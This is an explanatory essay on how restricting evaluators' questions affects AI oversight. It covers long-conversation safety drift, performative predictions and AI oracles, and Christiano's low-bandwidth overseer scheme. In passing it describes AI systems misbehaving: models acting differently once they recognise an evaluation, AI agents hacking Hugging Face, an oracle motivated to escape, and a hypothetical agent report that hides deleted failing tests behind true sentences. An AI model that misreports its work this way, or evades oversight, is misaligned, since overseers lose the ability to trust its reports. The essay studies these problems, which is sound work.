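# Restricting the Questions Used to Test AI Systems: What Oversight Gains and Loses

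## How questions are used to oversee AI systems, and how they can be restricted

People who oversee an AI system learn about it largely by questioning it. They set tests, probe for faults and ask follow-up questions, then use the responses to decide whether to release the system, keep it running or trust it with a given task. Often they can't ask everything they would like, because a contract, a law, a budget or the design of the test rules some questions out. They then miss any faults that only those questions would reveal.

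Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to an input with text, computer code or actions. An overseer is any person, team or automated system that judges such a system's behaviour and can act on the judgement. An evaluator is an overseer whose job is testing. A question, or query, is anything an overseer gives the system to see how it responds. It can be a one-line prompt, a conversation of fifty messages, or a task in a simulated office with its own mailbox and files.

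### What a response tells an overseer

A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights, rather than from rules written by developers. Reading the weights rarely reveals what the model will do in a given situation, so overseers watch what it does. One response shows how one version of the model behaved on one input on one occasion. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers, and careful evaluators repeat it and report how often a behaviour occurs. Anything they conclude about questions they did not ask is inference. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to survey, so evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant, and their guesses bias the result.

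Much of this questioning happens in benchmarks, which are standardised tests that give different models the same tasks so that their scores can be compared. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a key advantage of red teams is that they can adapt their questions to the particular system, which a benchmark cannot do. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

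An audit is a formal review of whether a system or organisation complies with a standard or policy, and questioning the model is only part of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most capable systems to also examine governance records, training processes and information security, and to interview staff.

### The permitted set and how it shrinks

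The permitted set is the questions an overseer is allowed to ask, and a restriction is a rule that removes questions from it. One of several reasons for such rules is that some questions push a model into responses too broken to be informative. The overseer does not always have a say in these rules. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

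A restriction can apply to a question's subject, its form, the length of the conversation, the realism of the setting, the number of questions, the freedom to ask follow-up questions, or the model and period being examined.

Restrictions by subject are the easiest to recognise. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) assembled 987 harmful questions, on subjects such as explosives and fraud, to find out whether a model becomes less safe when it can consult documents. They tested five models on a selection of the questions, using models with publicly available weights that they could run on a university computing cluster. They tested no commercial models, because the questions would have violated the terms of service, so the study does not show whether those models become less safe when they can consult documents.

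An overseer might be limited to direct questions or to multiple choice, or might be unable to set the model a simulated task. These restrictions matter because the form of a question can affect a model's score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same test items with and without answer options. Without the options, models scored 19.6 percentage points better on a test of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts) and 4.8 points better on a test of social bias, but 9.2 points worse on a test of general knowledge. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open ones, so the differences reflect the whole test procedure, including the scoring, and not a change in the models themselves. An overseer limited to one form would get only one of the two scores and have no way of estimating the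 other.

Another restriction limits the length of the conversation. An evaluator who may send only one message and read one reply cannot find faults that build up over many exchanges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite research in which models drifted away from their usual helpful manner during long conversations with harmless content, such as talk resembling therapy. In their own experiment, however, the models gave the fewest unsafe answers when they padded the input with irrelevant documents, so length alone does not seem to make models less safe.

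An overseer may also have to work in an invented setting, with a made-up company, fake emails and no connection to live tools. That is often sensible, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly identify tasks as evaluations and then behave differently than they would on similar tasks in real use. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is usually called evaluation awareness. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluator Apollo Research raised the possibility that evaluation awareness explained the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model.

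Limits on the number of questions are usually rate limits, which cap queries per minute or per day, or short testing windows. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. At a cap of 1,000 questions a day, five business days allow 5,000 questions and 20 allow 20,000. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits alone can prevent an evaluator from getting statistically significant results.

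Being free to ask follow-up questions is different from being allowed many questions. An evaluator might submit 200 questions on Monday, receive the answers on Friday, and find that the twelfth contradicts the fifty-seventh, with no chance to ask why. Even a million questions on the same terms would not help much to resolve that contradiction. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge. A short window tends to remove that freedom even where no rule forbids adjustments, since evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to adapt a method or rerun a failed test.

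Finally, a restriction can limit which models or time periods the overseer may examine. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

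### Internals, filters and refusals

Three other things get in an overseer's way and are easy to confuse with a restriction on questions.

One limit is on access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues call it black-box access when an auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. These levels of access don't determine which questions the auditor may ask. The Hugging Face investigators had an unusually rich record, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but could not ask the main model any questions. An auditor could equally be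 allowed unlimited questions without any access to the internals.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured separately how much queries and access to the model help an auditor. They trained small neural networks to carry out simulated audits, varying the number of queries, the depth of access and the size of the auditing network. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to some other input as its answer to the auditor's query. These findings suggest that an overseer who can ask only a few questions can sometimes compensate by examining the model's internals, depending on what the overseer wants to know.

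Restricting the answers an overseer can see is different from restricting the questions. Many developers place classifiers around a model, which are separate programs that screen the text going in or coming out. When an output classifier blocks a reply, the overseer has asked the question and the model has produced output, but the overseer never sees it. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access gives an auditor no way to study such filters apart from the rest of the system. As a remedy, Charnock and colleagues list letting evaluators switch the classifiers off. The Hugging Face investigators needed this when they used another OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts. Its cybersecurity classifiers caused problems until OpenAI let the investigators work without them. Restrictions on questions and answers can overlap. An input filter that the overseer cannot disable does, in practice,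 remove questions from the permitted set, and a multiple-choice test narrows both the question and the possible answers.

A model can also receive a question and refuse to help, which is informative if the overseer can tell why. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to answer a harmful question from one that is unable to find the answer in the documents it was given. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly without documents, 41.3% when one of the documents contained the answer, and 0.3% when the documents were irrelevant. The last figure is not good evidence of caution, because the model may simply have been unable to find the answer. A refusal clearly points to a working safeguard only when the model has been given the answer, which is why they included that condition in the test.

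### Matched and unmatched restrictions

Suppose a parcel company uses a language model to handle complaints. Customers fill in a form with a tracking number, a delivery date and one of eight problems from a menu. The company's software turns the form into a request and discards everything else, so customers never write to the model directly. Evaluators test the model only on requests of this kind. The model might give dreadful medical advice if asked, but customers have no way to ask for it.

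Suppose a second company puts the same model behind an open chat window and relies on the same test results. Its customers can type whatever they like, so one who asks about chest pain will get advice that no evaluator has seen.

Let P be the permitted set of questions and D the set of all questions that can arise in deployment. A restriction is matched when D lies entirely inside P. The parcel company's restriction is matched because the company enforces it on everyone who uses the deployed system. The second company's restriction is unmatched. Some of D lies outside P, so users can run into failures that the evaluators were not permitted to look for. Testing under a matched restriction is still incomplete, because evaluators ask only a sample of the questions in P and the system may fail on the ones they skipped.

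A restriction works only if it is enforced, and telling the model to stay on topic is a poor substitute for enforcement. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 single-purpose assistants, made by giving models written instructions that set out a role, the permitted requests and the forbidden ones. When asked exam questions unrelated to the role, three of the larger models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse 12% on average. When the same questions were reworded to look like requests within the role, the failure rate rose to 83%. Reminders in the prompt helped considerably, and newer models may do better. But this kind of restriction still fails whenever the model misjudges a request, whereas the parcel company's form works regardless of the model.

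Where one checks for the match also matters, because a deployed application usually wraps the model in other software, which can change a question before the model receives it. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue for testing the whole application because standing instructions, document retrieval and filters all influence its safety. Gringras tested an arrangement that splits a question into parts, hands them to several copies of a model and combines their replies. The splitting step removed the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions, so the copies received open-ended ones. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average, and Gringras says the change of form may have been responsible. If a company used this arrangement, let users submit only multiple-choice questions and tested only the bare model on those, it would wrongly believe that its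 tests matched the questions the model receives in use.

A match can also lapse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and expire when those conditions no longer hold. A matched restriction is one such condition. If the parcel company adds a box for "other comments" to its form, customers can then ask about chest pains, and the old test results no longer cover everything they can type.

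## Degenerate behaviour and the argument for restricting questions

A system's behaviour is degenerate when its responses have broken down, or when they carry no information about what the overseer wants to know. A chatbot that starts repeating itself after an hour of conversation has broken down. A forecasting system can be coherent but uninformative if its forecast brings about the outcome it predicts. Overseers who want to exclude questions on these grounds are usually concerned about very long conversations, predictions that change what they predict, or questions so odd or badly posed that the wording determines the answer.

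### Long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft gave selected testers a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's blog series *The new Bing & Edge* reported on February 15 that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Two days later the company limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Each new session started without any record of the last. According to Microsoft, the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

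Users asked for longer chats, and on February 21 Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. By the end of March the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

OpenAI acknowledged a more serious version of the problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

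In 2026 research, newer models still had trouble with conversations, even short ones. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on tasks stated all at once and on the same tasks spread over several turns. Spreading them out lowered average accuracy by 36.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on coding tasks throughout. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' medical questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 by the second follow-up.

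Length is only part of the cause. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of three models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found a pattern that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role of helpful assistant. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models in that role, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings moved them out of it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far from the role that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Because drift depends on what a conversation contains, this may be why padding the input with irrelevant documents did not make models less safe in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment.

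### Predictions that change what they predict

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Researchers hope that a system which cannot act is less dangerous. But *Predicting perverse donors* points out that an AI that only predicts can still affect the world through people's reactions to its predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a prediction performative when making it can change the reality it describes. Such a prediction may come true or prove false because people heard it.

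Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, asked which questions would be safe to put to an oracle that is far more intelligent than its users and wants to escape their control. Good questions have answers that do not depend on anyone knowing the answer. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving". Suppose the oracle must choose from a list L, which includes a blank answer ∅, and earns a reward R(o) for giving the answer o. A question is top answer preserving if

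arg max E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = arg max E[R(o′)],

where o′ ranges over the answers in L. In words, the answer with the highest expected reward is the same as it would have been had the oracle said nothing. Naming the company that was going to grow fastest anyway might help it grow faster still, but it remains the right answer. The worst questions let the oracle turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one by naming it.

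Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed a "counterfactual oracle", which has no incentive to influence anyone. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads its answer, and an automated system later rewards it for accuracy. On all other occasions, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of the quantity in question, F, given the event E that nobody reads the answer.

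They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without anyone reading a prediction, and people read a prediction of 6, it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would come true after people read it is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that people read.

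### Questions whose wording decides the answer

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether the number seven is more loyal than the number nine, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The model will pick one, but slightly rewording the question might well change its answer, and neither answer would reveal much about the model.

Sensible questions can have the same problem. For *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), researchers gave models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options half the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer moved by about 0.20, apparently because the models favoured options near the end of the list. The order of options also affects people's answers, but the effect is generally modest. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models' answers to questions from the World Values Survey sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or whether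 "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z. The order of the questions can matter too. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and that the effect varies between models, between releases and with the standing instructions. An overseer who asks such a question in only one form could easily mistake a habit of picking later options for an opinion.

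### The argument for leaving questions out

The argument for restricting questions in these cases has four premises:

1. Some questions produce degenerate behaviour.
2. That behaviour misleads the overseer or harms someone.
3. Leaving the questions out removes the harm.
4. The remaining questions are enough for the overseer's purpose.

If all four are true, overseers lose nothing by giving up the questions.

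Plenty of evidence shows that some questions produce degenerate behaviour, but the behaviour also depends on the model, so a list of bad questions soon goes out of date. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that small open models did at least 31% worse on maths problems when the problem was split across several turns, and that its training method recovered 75–100% of the loss. That training would have removed most of the reason for a rule against multi-turn maths problems.

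Overseers can review the list of excluded questions whenever the model changes. Somebody then has to ask those questions to find out whether they still cause trouble, so a restriction that binds every overseer all the time can't be kept up to date.

### Artefacts and what users meet

An artefact is a result caused by the test method rather than the system's own tendencies. Leaving out questions that produce artefacts seems harmless, but overseers may dismiss a behaviour as an artefact when users will later encounter it.

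Microsoft came close to doing this with Bing. Its post of February 15 said that drawing out the wrong tone took so much prompting that most users "won't run into it", and on February 21 it called long sessions "atypical". Its own testers had not typically encountered such sessions, although according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI had red-teamed the underlying model and Microsoft had red-teamed the chatbot in numerous further rounds. The public found the problem in about a week. Even 1% of conversations is not a small amount for a popular product, since it means 10,000 in every million.

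Some people talk to chatbots for far longer than any ordinary test lasts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers sought out people who reported harm, so we can't use the logs to estimate how common such conversations are.

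The conversation doesn't need to be unusually long either. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers on a scripted conversation about everyday matters such as cooking and replying to a friend. The user gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in message 21 or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The researchers then measured how often each model's reply to message 21 met that standard.

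| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions, so a lower standard of care for scattered hints does not explain the drop. The results call for some caution because another Claude model graded the replies, although one of the researchers graded 80 of them separately and agreed closely with it. The researchers also tested the models without the standing instructions, filters and memory that a consumer product may add, so the products may do better or worse.

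Defenders of a restriction can fairly point out that some failures are artefacts of the test. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed conversations from people who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But a different chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had written the earlier replies. The researchers acknowledge that this may push the tested model into a state it would never reach on its own, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

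Replaying conversations may also understate delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs. When the researchers replayed the conversations to GPT-4o itself, it showed this behaviour in 50.3% of its replies, against 86.2% in the original transcripts. They expected a gap because they had picked conversations that went badly, but they also suspect that the replay lacked features of the real product, such as memory of other conversations. An overseer who dropped replayed conversations as unrealistic would not find out whether the overstatement or the understatement was larger.

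A better way to identify an artefact is to keep the content of a question fixed and vary its form. Reversing the answer options in *Stance Drift* (2026) moved one of the study's main measures only from 0.570 to 0.584, so the order of the options explains little of that finding. But one kind of variation isn't always enough. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured which questions made models defer to a user's opinion. For one model and one scoring method, the pattern was nearly the same under two wordings of the opinion (a correlation of 0.92), but there was almost no correlation between the two orders of the answer options (−0.01).

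Varying a question's form also weakens the case for dropping questions that give misleading results. *Measuring the Machine* put each survey question to the models in 6 to 20 paraphrases, and the combined results were more stable. The results were misleading only when a question was asked in a single form.

What counts as degenerate also depends on what the overseer wants to know. A preference for the last option in a list is noise to someone studying a model's political opinions, but it is a serious fault if an employer uses the model to choose from a list of job applicants.

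### Removing the question or removing the tendency

Bing's cap kept conversations short but did not change how the model behaved in long ones. Microsoft didn't claim otherwise. In its April 2023 account, it listed the cap as a way of "limiting conversational drift" and said it was still evaluating other approaches.

A cap on turns per session can make some failures more likely. In Peart and colleagues' script, the signs of distress come in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. With five turns per session, each sign would have fallen in a different session, and the model would have had no record of the others. *SeDT* (2026) notes the same trade-off in ordinary tasks. Starting a new conversation improves a model's performance but discards the history, which the model needs when users reveal what they want bit by bit.

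Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper illustrates the difference between blocking a tendency and removing it. Besides the counterfactual oracle, they propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of harmless answers, such as "yes" and "no". This oracle would still prefer an answer that led to its release, but the list does not contain one. The counterfactual oracle has no such motive, because escaping earns it nothing. The difference matters when someone makes a mistake with the list or when people combine answers. Two oracles that may each send five bits can together send any of 1,024 messages, and some of those could be dangerous even though every five-bit message is safe.

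Developers have also tried to address the weakness in long conversations directly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs. OpenAI also added short safety notes that carry over between conversations, because some risks emerge only across separate chats. In its internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Lu and colleagues instead kept the models' activations within their normal range along the pattern they had found, which reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

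A restriction can be imposed quickly. Microsoft introduced its cap within two weeks of launch, while research on long conversations was still going on three years later. The cap was a reasonable stopgap, but it would be a mistake to treat good results under a cap as evidence that the model had improved. To find out whether a fix works, overseers have to ask the questions that the restriction removes.

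### What the remaining questions can answer

Whether the remaining questions are enough depends on their purpose. Five turns were enough for most people who wanted a search result. But Microsoft noticed that people also used Bing to explore the world more generally and for social entertainment, which it "didn't fully envision". Short sessions suited those uses less well.

For judging safety, the remaining questions can be badly inadequate. In Peart and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 9 points when the signs of distress come in one message and by 56 points when they are spread out. An overseer restricted to single messages would think the two models fairly similar. Testing some long conversations may not be enough either, because the results depend heavily on which ones the tester chooses. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*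 reports OpenAI's own figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations. This doesn't contradict Peart and colleagues' results, since it was an earlier model judged by a different standard.

Excluding performative predictions also rules out many useful questions. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), they occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people, which includes much of economics, politics and public health. Armstrong accepted that making oracles safe limits how people can use them. *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be both safe and useful, says that users of these oracles can't ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms.

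Indirect questions can recover some of what is lost. Suppose a funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. The funder asks the low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, funds that team and another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if the named team does better over the year. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. Some readers of the contest page still had concerns. One argued that if a hostile AI arose in the world where nobody read the answer, it could write the material the oracle was predicting, and so reach people in the world where they did read the answer.

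Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual approach itself. Once someone has read the answer, a prediction about what happens if nobody reads it describes the wrong world. People consult oracles because they want the answer to influence them. Heitzig worries that the oracle may get to choose between several predictions that would all come true. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. An answer of 10% would discourage the investors enough to make 10% correct, while an answer of 90% would lead them to invest enough to make 90% correct. The oracle's choice between these answers would then determine the company's chances.

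Heitzig's solution is to keep the question and change the form of the answer. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, which a fixed rule determines. Let f(C′) be the probability that results if readers adopt C′ as the answer. The oracle must report the smallest set for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Whichever part of the set readers adopt, the resulting probability is still in the set, and the oracle has nothing left to choose. The same approach works for other quantities. For the company that would have earned 6, the answer would be a range from 6 to 10.5, provided that readers react to a range at least as strongly as they would to its lower end alone, and no more strongly than they would to its upper end alone. A range is less precise than a single figure, but it remains true after people read it.

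### Restrictions that also bind users

The argument for restriction is much stronger when the restriction is matched, because the remaining questions then cover everything that users can ask. Bing's cap was matched, so testers who examined sessions of up to five turns would have covered every session length that users could reach. Before February 17, users could hold long conversations, but Microsoft's testers rarely did.

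Matching limits what users can do, and they may press the developer to relax the rule. When Microsoft raised its limit from 5 turns to 20, tests of five-turn sessions no longer covered turns 6 to 20. A developer may also match a restriction for only some users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues mention that Character.AI, a company whose users chat with AI characters, announced an end to open-ended roleplay for people under 18. Tests without such roleplay would be adequate for those users, if the company can reliably tell who they are, but not for adults.

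Wording is harder to control. A company can put every request into a standard form, but people using an open chat window will write however they like, including in capital letters. Predictions may be even harder to control. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when nobody reads a counterfactual oracle's answer, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle's prediction could include the effects of people reading the second one's answer. One laboratory with one oracle could follow this rule, but if several companies sold access to oracles, they would all have to enforce it on one another's customers.

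## Limiting what the overseer may read

A persuasive enough argument could turn an honest overseer against the task, and nothing that overseer approved afterwards would be trustworthy. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a drastic protection that he called security amplification. Overseers would read only pieces of text too simple to contain such an argument. They could then usefully ask only questions whose answers were simple enough for them to read.

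### How an input could corrupt an overseer

The proposal is part of a larger plan for training AI, in which a human overseer answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants, and developers then train a better assistant to imitate the result. To work out what repeating this process could achieve, Christiano imagines many copies of himself splitting up a problem.

Each copy normally cooperates, which means it is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. A copy might still lapse at random, perhaps on one day in a million. Using three copies and following the majority protects against such lapses. If the lapses are independent, the chance that two or more copies lapse on the same day is about three in a trillion.

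Using several copies doesn't help when something they all read causes the failure. Christiano calls a series of messages an attack if it makes the reader stop cooperating. An argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade ten identical copies. In an analysis of the proposal, William Saunders lists misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail as possible attacks. He adds that a corrupted copy could pass the attack on to the others.

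### Splitting questions into simpler ones

Christiano's remedy is to split every large question until no copy has to read anything complicated. Suppose someone asks whether the Spanish flu helped cause the Great Depression. One copy might receive only the question "When did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for an event. That copy can forward [a] to another copy without looking at what it stands for.

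Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and k_0 the complexity of questions the copies cannot split further. The proposal requires k_A > k_0. The group can then split any question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so a successful attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one copy. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

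Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that he would come up with Q if someone asked him for a random question. He imagines picking at random from many harmless ways of producing one, such as typing random characters or thinking of an event in his life. Half the time, he would think of a large question and take one of the smaller questions that arise in answering it. With logarithms to base 2, a question that he would produce once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits.

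Under this definition, a piece can be simpler than the question it came from. If every large question leads to N smaller ones, then

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers all the large questions Qᵢ that lead to the smaller question Q′. Suppose 100 equally likely large questions lead to "When did [a] happen?", and each produces 16 smaller ones. The small question is then at least 100/32, or about three, times as likely as any one of the large questions, and therefore simpler. If only 10 large questions led to it, the formula would give 10/32 and guarantee nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on the reader being unable to guess the large question from the small one, which also deprives the reader of context.

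Christiano did not think this was the right definition and expected that researchers could find a better one.

### How much an overseer could safely read

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack, and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He was unsure where in between attacks would appear. These are intuitions, though he also considered how many queries people could test. Someone who thinks up a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to reach 10⁸. But Christiano suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people sampling at random. No team could come close to testing 10³⁰ queries.

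Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at once if the number of possible inputs were this small:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

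Saunders calls an overseer under such a limit "low-bandwidth". A "high-bandwidth" overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each input and can read as much as time allows. Saunders concluded that Christiano's plan relied on low-bandwidth oversight, and warned people not to judge the plan by how sensible high-bandwidth oversight sounds.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2021 project that split up the task of summarising whole books. The project used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could take in about 1,500 words at a time, 150 times what the stricter limit allows.

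Saunders also observed that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. Someone could record the overseer's response to every permitted input in advance, and the group could then consult the table instead. At 30 seconds per entry, 10⁸ entries would take about 400 working years, which a large organisation could manage. Anyone who doubts that a group could do a task by consulting such a table many times should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

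### What the overseer loses

Christiano concedes that some abilities would suffer. People translate partly by intuition, which they can't explain and can only use when they see the whole sentence. The French phrase "il pleut des cordes" means that it is raining hard, but someone who sees one word at a time will find only the words for rain and ropes. If the task is split far enough, the group might only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common queries.

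He thought this might be acceptable if the group learned to use outside expertise, including human translators. But outside material can contain attacks too, so the group would have to weigh the benefit against the risk. Saunders also pointed out that low-bandwidth overseers can't use judgement that depends on seeing the whole task. Researchers would therefore have to work out explicitly how to reason, even about difficult philosophical questions, before they could use the method.

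### Faults visible only in the whole

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair its payment software, and the agent reports:

1. On Monday, 12 of the 400 tests failed.
2. On Tuesday, I changed the code that handles refunds.
3. On Wednesday, every test in the suite passed.
4. The suite now contains 388 tests.

All four sentences are true and no longer than ten words. Overseers who each check one sentence against the company's records will pass them all. Someone who reads the whole report can see that 12 tests have disappeared, and will suspect that the agent deleted the ones that failed. The restriction also applies only to the overseers. The manager who decides whether to release the software reads the whole report, and a hurried manager will conclude that the repair worked.

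The short question "Did the number of tests change?" would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of it without having seen the first and last sentences together. The overseers could compare every pair of sentences, but a 200-sentence report has 19,900 pairs, and some faults would involve three or more sentences.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests methods of detecting deception in models, labels an answer truthful if it misleads only through emphasis, framing or the omission of details nobody requested. Under this rule, each of the agent's four sentences would count as truthful, so such a report may not count as deceptive.

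In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) measured how well automated checkers detect this sort of deception. They shuffled the events in summaries of books and television episodes, then had a language model write them up in the new order. In one story, a man is violent, the couple break up, and the woman later goes out with someone else. The shuffled version makes it seem that her going out with someone else provoked the violence.

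The researchers scored each checker on how well it told true summaries from shuffled ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini scored 50.45 when it verified facts one by one and 64.23 when it judged the whole summary at once. Newer models may well do better with the whole summary, but a better model wouldn't help a checker that discards the order of events. Zheng and colleagues improved on the existing fact-by-fact methods by over 8% with a checker that also compares the order.

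People have similar trouble. In an experiment by Ought (2020), a research organisation, experts read film reviews and made true or false claims about them, supported by smaller claims and short quotations. Other experts chose quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. With cut-offs the researchers fitted to the data afterwards, the combined judgements rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Their accuracy was 69%, and with other cut-offs it was as low as 55%.

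Some errors came from missing context. One review called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were in high school. The rest of the review suggested they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. Another paragraph, read as a whole, was favourable to a film, although no single sentence in it said much about the film's quality.

Splitting claims more finely is not a reliable solution. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) notes that splitting has no natural end. A claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim about each state, and eventually into the claim that California exists. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. The survey reports better results for arithmetic.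 One system that checked financial claims against companies' filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims.

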